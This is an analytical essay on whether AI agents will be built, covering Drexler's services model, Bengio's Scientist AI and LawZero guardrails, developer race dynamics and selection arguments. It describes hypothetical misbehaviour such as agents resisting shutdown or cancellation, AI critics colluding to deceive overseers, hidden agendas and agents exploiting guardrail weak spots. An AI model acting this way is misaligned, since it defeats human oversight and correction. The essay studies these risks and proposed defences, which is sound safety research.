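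Readers can easily miss Drexler's forecast that agents are likely to be built. Owen Cotton-Barratt has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade. His sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, explains that Drexler mainly wants people to notice what they could build, so that they can choose better, and that his writing is neither a straight prediction nor quite a prescription. Skeptics such as Boudry can therefore draw on his arguments that intelligence doesn't require goals, but they can't cite him in support of the prediction that nobody will build agents.

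Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after the success of large language models. He thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, but admitted that the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, though companies still adapted it to focused roles. He had also argued that an AGI agent would be hard to build because it would have to combine so many functions in one system. He conceded that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

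Drexler now believed that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that their development "seems likely" even though AI services had made them less valuable. He treated this danger as part of the services model, in which harmful agents with superhuman abilities might appear "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He also noted that language models have no goals of their own but can easily play the role of a system that has goals, and in doing so become one.

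### Why anyone would build them

Drexler expects people to build AGI agents even though he sees no compelling value in them. In 2019, he mentioned scientific curiosity and the long-standing dream of human-like AI as motives. He considered these weaker than military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare, none of which he thought required such agents. In 2023, he added intellectual and institutional inertia, the convenience of thinking about AI as if it were a person, and bragging rights. He meant this list as a criticism, since he thought none of these reasons would justify an increase in existential risk.

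Someone may also build an agent to do harm or gain power. Drexler's 2019 report describes a system that can read and write on the internet and whose objective is to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a company's share price falling and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He considers people who build such "money-maximizers" an especially difficult problem.

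The other explanations don't fit the money-maximizer well, because its owner isn't sentimental or lazy. As long as the system works and nobody traces it, it is extremely valuable to its owner, and the harm falls on other people. The owner could ask a service for a list of trades and approve each one, but that would take effort and make it harder to deny responsibility. Drexler's claim about value is therefore more convincing as advice to society than as a description of everyone's private incentives.

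A few such people may be enough. Suppose 50 organizations could build a dangerous agent and each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one builds it that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Even if nearly all of them agreed with Drexler that the project is pointless, one would probably still build a dangerous agent within two years.

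### What training selects for

Drexler is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, according to the *About the Author* page of his newsletter, AI Prospects. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he published there in November 2025, explains why he doesn't expect goals to arise by default (Drexler, 2025). He argues that people base their expectations about intelligence on animals, which evolved. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so everything about animals, including their intelligence, developed to serve survival and reproduction.

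Machine learning training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it makes fewer errors on its tasks. Researchers keep the designs and training methods that produce useful systems. The system's own survival never counts as success, and developers routinely copy, pause and replace models. Drexler says this selection produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role.

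Drexler compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often at the expense of their ability to survive in the wild. This is only moderately reassuring, because a system can do great harm by pleasing people. Social media algorithms maximized engagement, as their developers intended, and Drexler blames them for addiction and polarization. His main concern in the essay is closer to passive loss of control than to a rebellion. He worries that AI will become so good at giving people what they seem to want that it damages their judgment and ability to act for themselves.

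In a note to the essay, Drexler distinguishes foundational from contingent agency. A system would have foundational agency if goals such as survival organized everything about it, as they do in an animal. Contingent agency results from particular conditions and design choices. His examples are reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with an environment, imitation of the goal-directed people in its training data, and designs that maintain a goal over time. He ends the list with economic pressure on AI and corporate entities, which he considers worse and marks "(beware!)". He thinks the distinction matters because developers and governments can change these conditions, whereas foundational drives would be inherent and harder to counter.

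This distinction helps in deciding how to prevent a problem, but not in judging how bad the problem would be. If developers reward the year-long route planner for total savings, it may learn to avoid cancellation. That would be contingent agency, which different training could have prevented, but the user would still have trouble cancelling the planner. Drexler's list also covers much ordinary commercial development, since companies use reinforcement learning, train on human writing, and want profits. So the AI industry might produce contingent agents through its usual practices, even if training doesn't produce survival drives by default.

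Drexler substantially revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. He now contrasts a "creature frame", in which people expect an intelligent system to behave like an animal, with a "resource frame", in which intelligence is a pool of abilities that people can organize as they like. He dropped the "beware!" from his warning about economic pressure, which is now about "profit maximization by AI/corporate entities". He also added a list of things he does not claim. In the new version, he states that AI systems can and do exhibit goal-directed behavior, and he accepts the arguments about instrumental goals for systems that meet the arguments' conditions.

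In another new passage, Drexler argues that people who use the creature frame have to show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that some ways of building capable AI avoid it. This is a fair reply to someone who says that intelligence inevitably brings dangerous goals. It doesn't answer someone who expects people to build agents deliberately, because that prediction holds if even one company uses an unsafe design, however many others use safe ones.

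### Curing cancer without giving anyone that goal

Drexler argues that biomedical research isn't one task, and that nobody would sensibly develop a single system to learn it as one. He is responding to a scenario that critics of advanced AI often imagine, in which a superintelligent agent is told to cure cancer. The agent might steal resources, cover the landscape with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments, since nothing in its goal rules this out. In the later essay, Drexler proposes organizing large projects into planning, choice, implementation and feedback, which he calls a "Structured Agency Architecture". Many human organizations already work roughly this way.

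Suppose a cancer institute has money for three new research programs. In the planning stage, several AI systems each propose a set of programs, and others criticize the proposals for weak evidence, risk to patients or high cost. Another system predicts which parts patients and doctors would object to. At the end of this stage, the institute has only a set of documents, and no one has been affected yet.

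The institute's directors then choose three programs, or send them all back with questions. An ethics board and a regulator also have to approve anything that involves patients. In the implementation stage, one system designs molecules, another operates the laboratory robots for six weeks on a fixed budget, and a third analyzes scans. Drexler wants to limit these systems' authority and resources, but he sees no need to limit their intelligence. The molecule designer could be far better at chemistry than any person, but it would have no laboratory or bank account, and its work would end once it delivered its designs.

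Separate systems compare the results with what the planners predicted and look for unexpected harm. If a drug damages the liver, the directors can stop the program or ask for a new plan. Revising the plan is a normal step in this arrangement, whereas researchers often worry that an agent will resist changes to its goal. Only the people at the institute have the goal of curing cancer, so none of the systems has a reason to kidnap anyone to achieve it.

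The arrangement depends heavily on the directors having a real choice. If the proposals run to thousands of pages, the directors will rely on the AI critics to explain them, and the critics might all make the same mistake or even cooperate to deceive the directors. Drexler argues that people can easily prevent such collusion by using many different systems with competing objectives, giving them different information and not letting them remember earlier rounds. He thinks good engineers would want most of this anyway. But an institute might well run the planners, critics and monitors on the same underlying model to save money, and lose much of that protection.

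Cancer research is also a favorable example because trials take years and the law already requires human approval, so the directors' meetings add relatively little delay. An online retailer that changes its prices every minute would find the same division a much greater hindrance, and would be tempted to merge the stages into an agent, a single system that plans, acts and learns from the results.

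### Whether people want agents

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, a blog post about the report, liked Drexler's picture enough to worry that he hadn't thought of it himself. He reads Drexler as assuming that someone will eventually build a self-improving agent, "if only for the lulz", but suspected there would be better reasons to build one. He imagined a paperclip company using AI much like that of 2019. The system studies how people have made paperclips before and suggests plans, which a person reviews and uses to make paperclips 10% more effectively. Alexander thought a Bostrom-style agent would do far better, so he expected pressure to build one. He added that Drexler disagreed, and that he didn't understand Drexler's reasons.

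Part of the explanation is that Alexander underestimated the services. He thought that automating every part of AI research would be an eccentric project that nobody would choose first, whereas Drexler considers it the natural result of existing trends. With fully automated research, the paperclip company could order new services that design machines nobody has thought of. An agent would still have the advantage of not having to wait for anyone's approval, but how much that matters would depend on the business.

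Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train. Developers might produce a system with common sense by letting it teach itself in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. This sounded to him rather like the evolution that gave humans their drives. Language models have since made this less of a worry. In 2023 Drexler noted that they had learned an enormous amount about the world with little or no acting in it, so developers could limit trial and error to particular tasks. This is good evidence that a system can gain broad knowledge without spending its training pursuing goals, but developers may still go on to build agents.

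In the online discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, disagreed with Drexler about whether general agents would have benefits. He also thought that "a system that maximizes expected utility" was a relatively clear concept. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Another participant agreed that the concept was clearer than "service", but not by much, because one can describe any behavior as maximizing some expected utility. Drexler's recommendation to build services and avoid AGI agents will be hard to enforce if developers can't agree on which of the two they have built.

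Another participant in the discussion predicted that if researchers discovered a single learning method that worked for everything, they would no longer need to build up general ability one service at a time. Someone would then build an AGI agent, because it could bring economic benefits that the services hadn't already captured. Language models are not such a method, but they brought the world somewhat closer to one, and Drexler's own forecast shifted in the same direction.

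Cotton-Barratt lists "the circumstances where people would want agents" among the important questions on which Drexler says little, though he adds that Drexler sometimes touches on some of them. In his 2019 report, Drexler states that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, but he doesn't estimate how many people will want them or how much freedom they will give these systems. Researchers who worry about agents need these estimates for their forecast, as do skeptics who dismiss it.

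Many customers don't want to coordinate a dozen services. A shop owner may just want to say "deal with my suppliers." Drexler's model allows for this because one service can coordinate the others. In 2023 he predicted that the services that deal directly with people would come to function like general agents that share their users' aims. He expected them to remain easier to monitor and correct because of how developers would build them. The shop owner would still see such a service as an agent, and companies have since sold products of both kinds. Some of the disagreement about whether services or agents will prevail is therefore about how a product works internally, since both sides expect people to buy it.

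### Containing the agents that people build

Drexler is less worried about agents than he might be because he expects superintelligent services to exist before they are built. Bostrom had described "superpowers", such as hacking or strategic planning, that could let an agent take over the world. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, only one agent can have a given superpower at a time, because it has to be much better at the task than everyone else combined. If defenders already have systems of similar ability, an agent that is brilliant at hacking is a serious opponent but doesn't have a superpower.

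He sketches how they might prepare. AI systems would compete to design attacks and defenses in simulations that deliberately favor the attackers. Before any dangerous agent existed, defenders would deploy the defenses that had survived, with far more resources than the simulations suggested they needed. They would then monitor what untrusted people and systems were physically able to do, and intervene when necessary. Alexander says this could include services that detect unusual activity and others that plan how to get rid of a rogue agent.

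A great advantage of Drexler's argument is that it doesn't rely on everyone behaving well. It does assume that AI services will arrive before AGI agents and that the right people will have them. In 2019 Drexler had good reason to expect that order, since he thought an AGI agent would be much harder to build. His later concession that language models had made general agents more accessible also weakens the case for containment. In some fields attack may be easier than defense, in which case defenders would need more than equal ability. This is presumably why he wants them to have far more resources.

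Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch and admits that it raises more questions than it answers. Surveillance thorough enough to limit every potential attacker would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and he doesn't claim to know how countries would agree to it. This is especially awkward for him because he worries more about people than about AI. In 2023 he wrote that he expected misaligned humans, acting through irresponsibility, power-seeking or malice, to be the "dominant threat".

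In his 2019 report, Drexler counts the reckless creation of an AGI agent as a "bad-actor" risk, along with deliberate crimes. This category therefore overlaps with loss of control. If a company ignored all the safer designs, built such an agent and could no longer stop it, Drexler would blame the company for what Bostrom would call loss of control.

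## Bengio's 2025 argument: a safe system without goals and a race towards agents

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that military and economic competition were already pushing developers towards general agents, whereas Drexler thought that neither required anyone to build them. They also proposed Scientist AI in their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, intending it partly for a world where companies build agents despite the risks.

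### Explaining without acting

Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that could explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. A user enters a question X and a possible answer Y, and the inference machine returns the probability of Y given X. If X describes a patient's symptoms and Y is "the patient has malaria", the output might be 0.3, but the system doesn't choose a treatment.

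The world model favors theories that are short and fit the data. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its initial probability, so a theory that is ten bits longer than its rival has to make the data 1,024 times more probable to be judged equally likely. The inference machine then averages over the theories instead of picking one. Suppose two equally simple theories explain a set of chemical measurements equally well. One predicts a 1% chance that heating a mixture will make it explode, and the other predicts 60%. Scientist AI should report about 30%. An ordinary neural network might report 1%, based on the first theory alone, because nothing in its training requires it to account for the second.

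The system also has to learn from human writing without picking up human motives. In the April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compares training current chatbots to training an actor, who learns to imitate and please people. Bengio would rather train a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say. Suppose an applicant in a job interview says "I agree with you." The data for Scientist AI would record only that the applicant said so. The system would treat "the applicant agrees" as a separate statement and estimate its probability, taking into account that the applicant wants the job.

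The applicant has a reason to lie because they prefer one outcome of the interview to another. A psychologist can explain the lie without caring who gets the job, which is roughly why Bengio and colleagues consider understanding safer than acting. In the talk, Bengio goes further than the paper by claiming that all loss-of-control scenarios involve agents. That seems too strong, since it leaves out passive loss of control.

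One objection is that science requires experiments, which are actions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system could propose experiments for people to carry out. It would look for those with the highest expected information gain, meaning those whose results should most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict a 50% chance that a crystal will form, the result is very uncertain but can't help tell the theories apart. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the experiment provides about half a bit of information on average.

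But a system that chooses experiments for what they will reveal has something close to a preference about the world. It might favor an experiment that tampers with its own sources of information. Bengio and colleagues suggest excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the AI's computations as if they were outside the world it studies. This works only if someone can define tampering well enough to exclude it.

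### Keeping goals out

A system can end up with a goal even if its developers never give it an explicit one, so Bengio and colleagues combine several precautions, starting with training. A system that learns by reinforcement can get more reward by changing the world. Scientist AI's training only adjusts its parameters to fit a fixed set of data, and what people do with its answers never affects its score. It would not get the kind of feedback that taught the route planner to steer its users towards a partner airline.

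Every question also goes to a fresh copy of the system, which has no memory of earlier questions, so asking the same thing twice should produce identical answers. This lack of memory makes it hard for the system to pursue a plan over time. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from clues in a question, so users should avoid mentioning the AI itself where possible.

Another problem is that some predictions make themselves come true. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail this month. If the system publishes a high probability, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it publishes a low one, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system designed only for accuracy could give either one, and its choice would decide whether the bank failed.

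Bengio and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bank is to fail, assuming that somebody deletes the answer before anyone reads it. This question has a single correct answer, which the system can't change by giving it. A second copy of the system can then estimate whether publishing the answer would be harmful. The disadvantage is that the forecast is for a world where nobody sees it. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam may be wrong if thousands of drivers see it and take another road.

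The system could also give any answer to a question with an impossible premise and still meet its training objective. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises. They would have to set the probability threshold carefully, or they might also block questions about unprecedented disasters.

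Their last argument is that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer than one without it that explains the same data. Ten bits of secret instructions would make the theory 1,024 times less probable, and a real agenda would probably need many more. But the penalty applies to the theories, so it offers less assurance about the inference machine, a neural network that only approximates the averaging. Nobody writes the network's internal workings in the language of the theories. Bengio and colleagues argue that the network would need all its computing power to make accurate predictions, leaving none for a plot. They consider both reasons plausible but say the threat needs more research.

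If the training worked perfectly, each question would have exactly one correct output, and the system would have no freedom to pursue anything. Real training only gets close to this, but more computing power should bring it closer. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current systems, in which more computing power can help an agent find harmful ways to earn its reward. Their strongest safety claims were about a system that nobody had yet built. Researchers had tested the methods only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

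### The pressures towards agents

Bengio and colleagues don't expect companies to stop building agents just because a safer design exists. They note that the leading AI companies already focus on general-purpose agents, and they list several pressures that keep the companies doing so.

One is profit. They cite an estimate by Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of about $10 quadrillion, and a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, raises the estimate to at least $15 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $10 quadrillion is worth the same as an income of $500 trillion a year forever, roughly four times the output of today's world economy. Such an estimate could be very wrong and still explain a lot of investment. A company with a 1% chance of capturing 1% of the $10 quadrillion would have an expected gain of $1 trillion, or $10 billion if the estimate were a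 hundred times too high.

However, the estimate covers human-level AI in general, and some of the value might come from systems without goals. A Scientist AI that helped researchers cure diseases would presumably be worth a great deal. The pressure to build agents depends only on how much more an agent would earn than a system without goals. Bengio addresses this in the April talk, where he says companies want AI to replace people in some jobs, and that this requires agency and the ability to plan over longer periods.

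As evidence that this was becoming possible, Bengio cited research by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measured tasks by how long they take people, and found that the length of the tasks the best systems could complete had doubled every seven months for five years. Bengio extrapolated that this trend would reach human level in about five more years. METR's results are good evidence that developers can build agents for increasingly long tasks, but they don't measure how many customers will use them.

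Countries also compete for military advantage, and their governments increasingly treat AI as a national security issue. Bengio and colleagues compare this competition to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage.

The remaining pressures are psychological or ideological. People who profit from AI, or who like to think of themselves as doing good, may convince themselves that the risk is small, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Others want to accelerate AI for utopian reasons and give little thought to the danger. Some would like more intelligent machines to replace humanity, and might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself. Well-meaning people could do the same to get a more human-like companion.

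Some developers take the risk knowingly, though. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's warning that technology executives are gambling with human extinction. The comparison to Russian roulette implies that they know the danger. Better evidence of the danger might change the mind of an executive who underestimates it, but would do less to stop one who already accepts it in order to compete.

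### A race that neither developer wants

Bengio and colleagues describe the competition in terms of game theory, without equations. A small example shows how two developers could both build agents even if each would prefer that neither did. Suppose each chooses between building predictors and building agents. If both build predictors, each earns 5. If only one builds agents, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. If both build agents, each earns 6, because agents also attract new customers.

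Each developer that builds agents also creates some risk of a disaster, which lowers both developers' payoffs by 2 on average. If only A builds agents, A ends up with 9 − 2 = 7 and B with 2 − 2 = 0. If both build them, each ends up with 6 − 4 = 2.

| | B builds predictors | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds predictors** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A builds agents** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

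A does better by building agents whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B builds a predictor, and 2 instead of 0 if B builds agents. The same is true for B. So both build agents and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each by building predictors. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bengio and colleagues conclude that "the only solution to such tragic 'games' is global coordination".

The example depends heavily on how much each developer expects to lose. A developer that switches to agents gains an extra 4 from customers and loses 2 from added risk. If it lost 5 instead, it would choose predictors even if its rival built agents. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that many machine learning researchers see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, from superintelligent AI. A developer that believed this and counted everything it stood to lose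 might well decide not to build agents.

Motivated reasoning therefore matters more to the forecast than it first appears, because competition can only push a developer into building agents if the developer thinks the danger is smaller than the reward. A company may also ignore most of the danger for financial reasons, since its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity might not count the disaster as a loss.

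Developers might also think that joining in would add little to the risk once someone else is building agents. Suppose the first agent project adds 6 to each developer's expected losses, but a second adds only 1, because one uncontrollable agent would be enough to cause the disaster. Each developer now does best by matching the other. If B builds predictors, A gets 5 by building predictors too and 3 by building agents. If B builds agents, A gets −1 by building agents too and −4 by building predictors.

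This version is more hopeful because each developer would want to keep an agreement to build only predictors if they were confident that the other was keeping it, whereas in the original example each would want to break it. Inspecting each other's work might therefore be enough. A developer who says "somebody else will build it anyway" may be in this second situation and could be willing to stop if others did.

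Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI would make coordination easier by providing many of the benefits of AI more safely. In the original example, suppose predictors became so useful that switching to agents brought in only 1.5 extra from customers instead of 4. The developer would still lose 2 from the extra risk, so switching would no longer be worthwhile. A safe design could therefore weaken the race towards agents without doing everything an agent can, if developers take the remaining risk seriously.

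### How a user can turn a predictor into an agent

Even if every developer adopts a safe design, users can still turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Bengio and colleagues repeat this warning in their summary of the paper.

Suppose someone wants to rescue a drooping basil plant. They write down that the soil is dry and the plant is on a sunny windowsill, then ask the predictor how likely the leaves are to be upright in two days if someone waters the plant, if someone moves it into the shade, and if someone adds fertilizer. The predictor returns probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, so they water it.

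Two days later, the leaves are still drooping and the soil is soaked. The owner adds this to the description and asks about three more actions. The predictor now gives a probability of 0.05 for watering the plant again, 0.25 for waiting, and 0.6 for moving it to a pot with drainage holes. The owner repots the plant, finds some rotten roots and cuts them off. The owner stops asking the predictor about the plant once the leaves have recovered.

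The predictor answered six separate questions without a goal of its own. The owner supplied the goal by choosing what to ask, kept the memory in their notes, and carried out the actions. But a short program could take over the owner's part. It could read a moisture sensor and a camera, put the same kinds of questions to the predictor, and choose the action with the highest probability. It could then run a water pump and add the new readings to its notes. The whole system would be an agent, because it would observe its surroundings and act on them to achieve a goal, even though nobody had changed the predictor.

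The design's precautions can stop the predictor from manipulating its user, but none of them would prevent this, because they can't control what the user does with an honest answer. The predictor still forgets everything between questions, but the program keeps notes. The program can even ask what would happen if someone watered the plant and nobody ever read the answer, and then water the plant.

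The basil agent is harmless because it has only a few possible actions and a goal it can achieve within days. A more ambitious program might generate thousands of plans and look for the one most likely to keep the plant alive for five years. Some of the plans that the predictor rated most likely to work might stop the owner from unplugging the pump, and the program would carry one out unless something blocked it. So the system as a whole could pursue the instrumental goal of staying switched on even though the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues recognize this danger and warn that choosing plans by their probability of success could work much like maximizing a reward.

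They propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks harmful answers, but they stress that technical measures also need support from laws and treaties. A guardrail can protect a careless user who leaves it on, but it offers less protection against someone with their own copy of the system. Bengio said in the April talk that when anyone can download a model, people can delete the code containing the safety conditions.

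Such an agent may be inefficient. A program that compares 20 actions at each of 50 steps needs 1,000 answers from the predictor, whereas a system trained to act could do the same task with 50 decisions. Companies would therefore have another reason to train agents directly, besides the disadvantages of keeping a person in the loop, which Gwern emphasized. But someone who already had a very capable predictor could build such an agent without training anything.

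### Testing the forecast

Bengio and colleagues base their forecast mainly on incentives and historical comparisons. They don't present data on how many people use agents, or on whether customers choose them over equally capable systems that only answer questions. General-purpose agents were so new in February 2025 that there was little usage to measure. The argument gives good reasons to expect companies to try building agents, but is less informative about how much freedom customers will give them.

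The Cuban Missile Crisis is also an imperfect comparison. It shows that governments will risk a catastrophe to gain an advantage, but it is also evidence that rivals can back down, because the two governments negotiated and removed missiles once they saw how close they were to war. The crisis lasted less than two weeks and both sides knew that the weapons worked, whereas an AI race could continue for years while the developers disagreed about whether there was any danger.

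Competition has sometimes made technology safer. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety records and regulators impose standards. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also point out that nuclear energy became much safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

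These comparisons are encouraging about ordinary failures, because customers can see an accident and choose another company. They are less relevant to a disaster that nobody survives to learn from. Passengers also bear much of the risk of a plane crash, whereas someone who buys an AI agent could benefit from it while everyone else shares the risk. Regulators would probably have to do more than they did in aviation.

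### What competition selects for

Bengio and colleagues also claim that competition is "selecting for AIs that are more agentic and autonomous, and therefore, more dangerous". They cite *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between corporations and between militaries will produce agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some are more successful than others, and that the next generation inherits their traits. Hendrycks thinks AI development meets these conditions and will therefore favor selfish systems.

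Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet has produced many obedient and gentle dogs. Like Drexler, they compare AI to domestic animals, because companies decide which systems to develop further. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that decades of selecting chess computers for ability have not made them any harder to control. Buyers have an obvious reason to prefer obedient systems.

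This reply separates two properties that the word "agentic" can cover, working without help and having lasting goals. A hospital may well prefer a system that can organize a week of operations by itself to one that needs approval for every change. The hospital would gain nothing if the system also wanted to be running next year. The incentives that Bengio and colleagues describe clearly favor systems that finish tasks by themselves, but they are much weaker evidence that competition favors systems with lasting goals of their own.

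In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complains that Hendrycks offers a verbal argument where a formal model would be very useful. As a crude model, suppose 1% of AI systems have lasting goals, and that in each generation developers copy these systems 20% more often than the others. After 20 generations, they would make up about 28% of all systems. If developers copied them 20% less often, their share would fall to about 0.01%. Competition could therefore make lasting goals common or nearly eliminate them, depending on whether they make a system more or less attractive to the people who choose it.

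People who breed AI systems can only select for what they notice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without their control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system behaves dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will behave dangerously about ten times a day.

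Müller and colleagues also think there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. If so, developers might accept less control to get a more useful system, even if they would never give up control for its own sake. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. They don't think this understanding makes a system selfish, but a system that already had its own goal could use it to hide that goal.

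The length of the task matters too, because a system that runs a company's purchasing for a year would have the same reason to avoid interruption as the year-long route planner. Customers would give an AI this reason just by assigning it long jobs, even if they didn't want it to have lasting goals. Bengio expects companies to automate these jobs. Developers could still limit the risk by dividing the work into shorter tasks or training the system to accept interruption.

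AI systems may also gain power without having any goals of their own. Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that current language models contain goals "as a river contains water", because millions of users constantly bring new ones. But the companies that run the models protect them from attack, improve them and buy them more computing power, which is much of what researchers fear an agent would do for itself. Estep expects this to gradually transfer more decisions to AI, without any system seizing them.

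The same process could make AI hard to switch off. According to an essay in TIME, people will come to depend on AI systems and be less likely to turn them off, for instance because a power grid relies on them. A hospital that used one agent to schedule every operation would hesitate to shut it down midweek, even if the agent did not resist.

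## Bengio's 2026 plan: building agents from a predictor without goals

By 2026, Bengio no longer presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he concedes that he could have explained the idea better, because he had focused on the predictor's lack of goals without explaining how it would help when people want agents. He says companies could soon use the predictor as a guardrail on their existing agents. It would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. Later, he wants to build an agent from the predictor itself. He is developing both at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025.

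Critics of the design had pointed out that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal, as the basil plant example showed. In his long-term plan, Bengio now proposes to do this deliberately, while also asking the predictor which actions would be harmful.

Bengio still expects economic pressure to favor agents. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, he says agents' abilities are growing rapidly partly because automating human work is commercially valuable.

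### Learning from what people say

Most of the training data would be things people wrote, many of them false. LawZero would label these statements as "communication acts" and record who made them, where and when. It would label a much smaller set as facts, including computer-checked proofs, program outputs and, with some care, scientific measurements. Engineers would choose the label for a whole source at once, so nobody would have to check individual statements.

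If many websites stated that the Earth is flat, the system would estimate separately whether the claim is true, as with the job applicant's "I agree with you". The claim conflicts with so much other data that its probability should be close to zero, however often people repeat it.

The verified facts are included mainly so that the system learns the format of a factual statement. A theorem about prime numbers contains no information about psychology, but the system can learn the format from it. Users can then ask about psychology in that format and get an estimate of what is true rather than a guess at what someone would say.

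Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, wasn't sure this would carry over from mathematics to subjects like psychology. Bengio replied that if it didn't, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, indicating uncertainty. That failure would be fairly safe, but a system that was uncertain about most questions about people would be a poor basis for an agent. Bengio and colleagues treat successful transfer as an assumption that researchers still have to test.

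### Training only on the past

Bengio's central rule for training, which he now calls "consequence invariance", is still that developers never reward the system for what happened after someone used its answers. In their 2026 theory paper, Bengio and colleagues also apply the rule to the choice between finished versions. A company would violate it by letting customers try two versions of the predictor and keeping the more popular one. Software companies routinely improve their products this way, and they would have to give that up to follow the rule.

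The paper expresses the rule as a symmetry between futures. If two futures were equally likely given everything that had happened before anyone used the system, neither the ideal predictor nor the training process should favor one over the other. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and the system's forecasts influence the direction. Forecasts that always pull the number towards +5 violate the symmetry because they favor that future over its mirror image, −5. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, the rule doesn't exclude forecasts that pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

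They also have a new way to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts. In 2025, they wanted the system to predict whether a bank would fail on the assumption that nobody would read the answer. Now they want it to estimate what would happen if it published a particular answer. If more than one answer would be accurate, the program around the predictor (the "scaffold") would choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the less harmful one. This is still a decision about what happens in the world, but people can read the rule, which they couldn't do if the decision were made inside a neural network.

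### From guardrail to agent

Companies already use AI to monitor their agents, commonly either a small, specialized model or a full-sized language model. Bengio thinks a smarter agent may easily fool the small model, while the full-sized one may itself be dishonest. Wiblin mentions that Anthropic has its Mythos model monitor other copies of Mythos, which makes little sense if the company doesn't trust Mythos. An honest predictor would at least be independent of the agent it monitors.

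But an agent that someone else has trained could learn which harmful actions the guardrail fails to recognize. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no neural network is free of errors. Theoretical work from 2025 similarly shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful request.

Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and to serve as the guardrail. The scaffold would use it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and separately how likely the action is to cause harm. The network would also give a confidence range for each estimate, so the scaffold could reject an action if the estimate of harm was unreliable. Because LawZero would control all of the training, it could keep the part that chooses actions from exploiting the guardrail's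 weak spots. A company that only attaches the guardrail to somebody else's agent doesn't have that control.

### Choosing an action and a threshold

Suppose a hospital finds a security hole in its patient records system and asks an agent to close it by morning. The agent considers three actions, and the predictor estimates each one's chance of succeeding and its chance of causing an outage that delays treatment.

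| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: install a patch on every server now | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| B: test the patch on one server, then install it overnight | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| C: only tighten the firewall | 0.3 | 0.0001 |

If the harm threshold is 0.01, the guardrail blocks A, and the scaffold chooses B because B is more likely to succeed than C. If the threshold is 0.1, the guardrail blocks nothing and the scaffold chooses A. The predictor gives the same six numbers in both cases, so the change in choice comes entirely from the threshold, which is a setting in the scaffold.

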